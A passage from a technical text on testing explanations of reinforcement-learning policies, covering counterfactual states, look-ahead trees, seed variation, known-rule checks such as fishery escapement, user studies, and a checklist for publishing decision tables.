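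In the MountainCar graph, the car alternates between its actions at the bottom of the valley, then usually stops accelerating once it is high on the left slope. CAPS marks the group of states high on the slope as critical. McCalmone and colleagues interpret this, plausibly given the physics, as building up momentum and then coasting to the goal. But if the group at the bottom includes both leftward and rightward motion, some of the alternation may come from the grouping. A car that always accelerated in the direction it was already moving would also appear to alternate between actions there.

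The marking is also less informative than its name suggests. For agents that choose at random, CAPS marks the tenth of groups in which the action probabilities are most concentrated. This shows where the agent is most consistent, but an agent can be very consistent about something unimportant. CAPS also always marks some group, because it marks a fixed share of them.

In a user study, 70 per cent of the people given a CAPS graph correctly identified both the car's situation and its next action, compared with 16 per cent for the better of the two rival graphs. Only the CAPS graph had labels in words, which may explain much of the difference.

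For an agent with few variables, the graph's arrows are its main addition, because a decision table doesn't show which row comes next. A cycle in the graph could show that two pricing agents keep returning to the same prices, but not why, since a punishment scheme and a mechanical return to an attractor can produce the same arrows.

### What would have changed the action?

A counterfactual state is an altered version of the current state in which the agent would act differently. Matthew Olson and colleagues used a neural network to generate pictures of such states for Atari agents. When the policy is simple, an investigator can search for these states directly.

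The linear MountainCar policy that Kohler and colleagues printed pushes right when the car is at rest at position −0.5. It would push left if the car were at the same position with a leftward velocity of just over 0.009, or at rest just beyond position −0.30. The velocity change is 6 per cent of the velocity range, and the position change is 11 per cent of the position range. The velocity change is therefore smaller by this measure, although another distance measure could reverse the order.

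An altered state gives a more specific explanation than a feature attribution, because it gives a value at which the action changes, and anyone can test that value. But a search for only the nearest state with a different action may return a state that is impossible or that training never reached. If the nearest alternative for the warehouse robot is state C, the explanation "it would have gone north from there" is true only because north is the first column in the table.

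An alteration can also change more than the investigator intended, which Atrey and colleagues call a fat-hand intervention. For example, moving a player in a game also changes its distance from every enemy, so if the action changes, the player's position itself may not be the reason. A small table makes this problem easier to check for, because the investigator can hold every other recorded variable fixed and see whether the resulting state is possible.

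### Looking several steps ahead

In *SPOTting the Future*, Gozlan and Goldman (2026) compare possible futures. From the current state, their method draws several actions from the policy and uses a simulator to find where each distinct action leads. It repeats this from every new state to build a tree of fixed depth. The main path takes the most frequently drawn action at every step. The alternative path starts with the second most frequent action, then takes the most frequent one at each later step.

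Gozlan and Goldman apply it to a simulated road junction, where an agent recommends traffic signals and a human operator decides whether to accept them. The software turns the two paths into short texts about the traffic in eight lanes. They report that the tree shows later effects of a decision that single-step Shapley values can't. They designed the disruption in their test scenario to expose this weakness of Shapley values, so the case study illustrates the problem without measuring how often it matters.

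They also prove that, with enough draws, the most frequent action in the tree is the policy's most probable one, but with few draws it may not be. If the policy chooses between two actions with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, the less probable action comes up more often in about 27 per cent of samples of ten draws and about 2 per cent of samples of 100, with ties settled by coin toss. For a simple agent, this sampling is unnecessary because the investigator can read the probabilities from the policy.

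The method also misrepresents greedy agents, because it converts Q-values to probabilities by making each action's probability proportional to exp(Q). The warehouse robot always goes east from state A, but in the tree it would do so only 86 per cent of the time. In state D, the action it actually takes would have a probability of only 28 per cent. Doubling every Q-value would raise the figure for state A to 99 per cent without changing the robot's behaviour. The frequencies therefore describe an invented random agent, so an investigator should instead build the tree from the greedy action and a few chosen alternatives.

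As with the forced price cut in the pricing experiments, the alternative action may turn out badly only because the learnt policy acts poorly afterwards. The method also simulates each action only once from each state, so a branch shows one possible outcome, which may be unrepresentative if traffic arrives at random.

For a simple agent with a reliable simulator, the two paths are still a useful addition to a decision table because they show consequences as well as actions. They also make it easy to assume, perhaps wrongly, that the agent chose its signal to prevent a traffic jam shown on the alternative path. The jam is the simulator's prediction, and the agent may not predict anything. A frozen agent would pick the same signal even if a new road had made the jam impossible, as long as the variables it receives were unchanged.

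## How can an explanation of a policy be tested?

An investigator can use an explanation of a frozen policy to predict the agent's actions in states she hasn't looked at yet, and to predict which changes to a state will alter the action, then check these predictions against the policy. She can also retrain the agent to see whether the explanation still fits, and try her method on a policy whose rule she already knows. An explanation can pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

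### Predicting the next action

The simplest test is to guess the agent's actions from the explanation alone. Guesses from the battery agent's charge table match its actions in 660 of 1,000 steps, the same score as the surrogate that used only charge. Guesses from the price rule match in all 1,000.

Always guessing "buy" would be right 500 times, so the charge table helps predict the agent. As with surrogates, a good score doesn't show that the agent uses the variables in the explanation.

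The test states should come from roll-outs that were not used to build the table, because a table with one step in each cell would reproduce its own record perfectly. Investigators should hold back whole roll-outs rather than single steps, since neighbouring steps are often nearly identical. Some test roll-outs should also come from different conditions. For example, if prices changed too fast for the battery to fill or empty, the charge table might do no better than chance.

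Before showing their explanation model to anyone, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) measured how well it predicted agents' actions in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*. The model combines a hand-drawn graph of which quantities affect which with equations fitted during training. At best, it correctly predicted 95 per cent of an agent's actions in a small version of StarCraft II, 86 per cent in pole balancing and 57 per cent for a walking robot. Pole balancing has only two actions, and the paper doesn't report the score for always guessing the more common one, so the 86 per cent is hard to judge.

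The model's answers to "why" questions also include a goal, such as destroying more enemy units. The goal comes from the researchers' graph, so the answer would be the same for any agent that took the same action in the same state. Accurate predictions therefore don't support the goal part of the explanation.

### Changing the state

If the battery agent hoards energy, it should buy even when its battery is full and the price is high. In the high-price slice of the decision table, it sells at every charge level, which refutes the hoarding explanation. For a larger agent, such a result applies only to the states tested, and the investigator should write down her prediction before looking at the agent's decisions.

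*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations that consist of altered pictures. A neural network changes a Pac-Man screen in a way intended to make the agent choose a different, specified action. When the researchers fed the altered screens back to three agents, the agents chose the specified action in 46 to 59 per cent of cases, compared with 20 to 28 per cent for an earlier method. In the other cases, an explanation such as "the agent would have moved right if the screen had looked like this" was false. Some failures may be due to the test itself, because the agents normally receive four successive frames, and the researchers gave them four copies of one altered frame, which removes all movement.

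Even when altering the screen changes the agent's action, the result supports only a limited claim. In one example, Pac-Man takes the short route to a pill when the ghost is removed, and Huber and colleagues conclude that the agent is afraid of the ghost. The test shows that the ghost affects the agent's route in that state. Fear would imply much more, such as avoiding ghosts elsewhere in the maze.

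### Retraining with other random seeds

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as a network's starting weights and the agent's exploratory moves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs of a simulated running robot that differed only in their seeds. The researchers split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed significantly. If the groups had been labelled as different algorithms, one could have been reported as better than the other. *Let's Play Again* (Clary, Foley and colleagues, 2019) argues that researchers should publish the whole distribution of a trained agent's scores instead of a single figure.

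Two runs can also earn similar returns and behave differently. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure this as

divergence = average of D(πᵢ(s), πⱼ(s)) over pairs of runs i, j and visited states s

where D is any measure of the difference between two sets of action probabilities. For deterministic policies, D can be 0 where the runs choose the same action and 1 where they don't. The divergence is then the share of visited states, weighted by visits, in which two runs disagree.

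Small differences in learnt values can produce large differences in behaviour. Suppose an agent from one training run learns a value of 1.0 for going east and 0.9 for going north, and an agent from another run learns the reverse. If both choose greedily, the first goes east and the second goes north. If they instead chose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the learnt value and the temperature T is 1, the first would go east 52.5 per cent of the time and the second 47.5 per cent.

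Hussing and colleagues prove that two such policies stay close if the temperature rises in proportion to the disagreement between their values. A single run can't measure its disagreement with other runs, so their method substitutes the disagreement between two value networks within the run. Across 18 control tasks, it reduced divergence by a factor of up to about 100 and the variance of returns by about half. They point out that consistency alone is easy to achieve, because an agent that always did the same thing would be consistent.

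Retraining can change an explanation even when the behaviour stays the same. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 small networks with different seeds to imitate the same taxi policy. They calculated every state each network could reach and found that 82 behaved identically while completing five jobs. A table of averages over visited states would be the same for all 82, but the rankings of their most important variables differed. For example, fuel came second for some networks and the taxi's horizontal position came second for others. The differences were modest among the 21 policies the paper lists, which all had the same four variables in the top four places.

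They then gave five of the identical policies more jobs. The table shows the probability of finishing them all.

| Jobs | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 88% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 18% | 94% |
| 8 | 0% | 23% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gross and colleagues attribute the split to the policies' internal differences. The number of completed jobs is one of the inputs, so the longer tasks probably gave the networks states that their training examples didn't cover. The experiment doesn't show whether someone could have used the rankings to predict which policy would fail.

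An effect that is statistically significant in one run can differ in size or sign in another. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a measure of behavioural dependence for three runs with the same reward. The values were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each significant against that run's own controls. Those controls measure noise within a run, so they can't show how much the effect varies between runs.

The opposite mistake is to attribute measurement noise to the seed. In the robot-arm tests in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), the same trained policy scored differently when tested again. For one type of policy, seed 0 succeeded in 19 of 50 attempts and the other seeds in 27 or 28, but chance could explain the differences between seeds at each amount of training data. For another type, the seeds did differ, mainly in whether the arm started moving. An investigator who compares visited averages should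 therefore repeat the roll-outs of each frozen policy before comparing policies.

A few runs leave a lot of uncertainty about how common a pattern is. If it occurs in only three quarters of all possible runs, there is about a 6 per cent chance that ten runs will all show it.

If a pattern returns after retraining, the training method regularly produces it, but its interpretation may still be wrong. The battery agent would appear to hoard after every retraining if charge and price stayed correlated, and the warehouse robot's untrained cells would show "north" every time. Retraining may also fail to reproduce a pattern that correctly describes the one agent a company uses.

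### Trying the method on a known rule

An explanation method can create the pattern it reports. An investigator can check for this by applying the method to a policy whose rule she wrote herself. The battery agent served this purpose, and the hand-written punishment rules in the pricing audit served a similar one.

Problems with a known best policy offer another check. In simple models of a fishery, the best rule is constant escapement, which leaves the same amount of fish in the sea every year:

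catch = stock − a if the stock is above a, and 0 otherwise

In the standard model of growth, a stock grows fastest when it is half the largest stock the sea can support. In an invented fishery where that maximum is 1, a stock of X grows by X(1 − X) after each season's fishing. The best rule leaves 0.5, which grows to 0.75 by the next season. At 0.75, the best rule catches 0.25 and leaves 0.5 again, and so does a simpler rule that always takes a third of the stock.

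| Stock before fishing | Catch under constant escapement | Catch when boats take a third |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Without random shocks, a fish stock that starts at 0.75 stays there under either rule, so tables of averages over the visited states would be identical. The investigator can tell which rule the agent follows only when the stock is at a different level, either after a bad year or because the investigator set it there as a test.

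In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021) trained a neural-network agent on a fishery with random growth and plotted its quotas against those of the best rule. The agent's total reward over 100 simulations was indistinguishable from the optimum, so reward alone would not have revealed that its quotas were slightly too low, especially for large stocks, which rarely occurred in the simulations.

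This comparison tests what the agent learnt. To test a decision table as well, an investigator would make one table from the agent and another from the exact rule. Any difference between the exact rule and its table comes from the way the table is made. For example, if the bands are 0.2 wide and stocks are spread evenly, the table gives an average catch of 0.025 for the band from 0.4 to 0.6, although the rule forbids fishing in half of that band.

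In *Pretty darn good control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023), an agent again recovered constant escapement in a model with one species. With three species, its policy had a similar shape, but the amount of fish it left depended on the other stocks. The one-species result makes the three-species policy more believable, but the harder model had no known optimum to compare it with. The researchers also smoothed the agent's noisy policy, so an investigator should check that any pattern in the smoothed version also appears in the original.

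They also found that there can be more than one best rule of a given type. Each time they searched for the best pair of escapement levels for two harvested species, they got a different pair, with no discernible difference in performance. An agent whose policy differs from a known best rule may therefore have found another that is just as good.

### Can people use the explanation?

An explanation can be accurate and still be of little use to its readers. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared two kinds of decision tree. Participants first memorised the policy of an agent called Alice in a maze, which was to go up in one half, down in the other and stay put if blocked. They then used the trees to predict another agent's moves. A complete tree gave that agent's action everywhere, while a contrastive tree gave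 it only where it differed from Alice's and read "same as Alice" elsewhere.

The agents followed randomly generated rules, so the researchers knew the right answers. They kept only rules that both kinds of tree reproduced with at least 99 per cent accuracy, so the study doesn't show how often trees reach that accuracy. Of 87 recruits, 36 failed the practice questions, and the results cover the other 51.

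| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive | Significant advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | small | 86% | 80% | complete rated easier |
| small | large | 83% | 72% | complete faster and rated easier |
| large | large | 90% | 80% | complete faster |
| large | small | 84% | 92% | none |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant, even when the contrastive trees were half the size of the complete ones. Contrastive trees might do better when the complete trees are too large to read, or when the familiar policy is the reader's own, since a doctor, for example, doesn't have to memorise her usual practice.

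Madumal and colleagues divided 120 people equally among four groups, who watched clips of the StarCraft II agent with different explanations or none. They then predicted its next action in eight new clips, scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one. People averaged 10.9 out of 16 with causal explanations and 8.5 with none. Someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8, so people learned very little from watching the agent without an explanation.

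The causal group also rated its explanations as more satisfying, complete and sufficiently detailed than did a group whose explanations only listed relevant variables. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Madumal and colleagues suggest that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player, in which case low trust would be appropriate.

In the Pac-Man study, Huber and colleagues tested participants' understanding by showing them five game states for each of three agents and asking which objects mattered most to each agent's strategy. The average score, out of 3, was 0.8 without altered screens, 1.18 with the older method's screens and 1.65 with the new method's. But people who saw altered screens were no better at choosing which agent should play for them. Neither method made participants more satisfied, and those who saw the older method's screens were significantly less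 satisfied than those who saw none. Some participants complained of visual flaws in the pictures.

Two problems make the gain in understanding less certain. The researchers excluded people who never looked at the altered screens, but one group had no altered screens, so they kept all 30 people in that group and only 23 of 30 in the other. Those 23 may have been more attentive. The researchers also took the correct answers from the rewards used in training, but an agent doesn't necessarily attend to the things its reward is based on.

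Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, found that generated pictures improved people's results on almost every measure. Their agents learnt to make coffee in a small game world that never changed. The researchers then moved, blocked or removed an object, and 70 participants had to work out what had made the agent fail. All of them saw a video and four snapshots. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with a generated picture of what the world should have looked like for the agent to act correctly. These participants identified the cause in 64.9 per cent of cases, compared with 26.5 per cent for the others. They also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and took about as long as the others.

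The large gain is partly due to the task. The researchers had deliberately overfitted the agents to the original world, so the generated pictures probably resembled that world, and participants could find the altered object by comparing two pictures. Such a comparison is useful for diagnosing a fault, but it doesn't show that participants could predict what the agent would do elsewhere. It is also unclear whether more trust was a good result, since the agents had failed in all four scenarios.

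Satisfaction with an explanation can't replace a test of understanding, since readers of language-model explanations valued passages that contained invented facts. In a fair test of a decision table, people would predict the agent's actions in new states, including rare ones, and their accuracy would be compared with that of people who had no table. Asking people how confident they are would show whether the table makes them more confident without making them more accurate.

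### Publishing a decision table

The following procedure combines these tests with the earlier checks on averages. Steps 2, 6, 8 and 9 generally require access to the agent. Someone who has only a log should publish the table as a description of recorded behaviour and leave out claims about why the agent acts as it does.

| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Make a table from a hand-written rule with similar variables. | mistaking a product of the method for a feature of the agent |
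| 2. Freeze the policy, and state where the roll-outs start and how long they last. | mixing exploratory moves with learnt ones, or hiding which states the averages cover |
| 3. Print the number of steps in each cell and mark untrained cells. | reading initial values and ties as learnt choices |
| 4. Print the share of each action, or the spread beside each mean. | reading a mixture of extremes as a moderate action |
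| 5. Move the band edges by half a band and compare the tables. | mistaking an effect of the cut points for a pattern in the policy |
| 6. Add slices or partial dependence for each variable discussed. | crediting the agent with a response to a variable it ignores |
| 7. Predict actions in new roll-outs, and compare the score with always guessing the commonest action. | publishing a table that fits only its own record |
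| 8. Retrain with at least ten seeds and report how many runs show the pattern. | presenting an accident of one run as typical |
| 9. For each statement about why the agent acts, name a change that could refute it, and try that change. | adding a motive that the agent's behaviour doesn't support |
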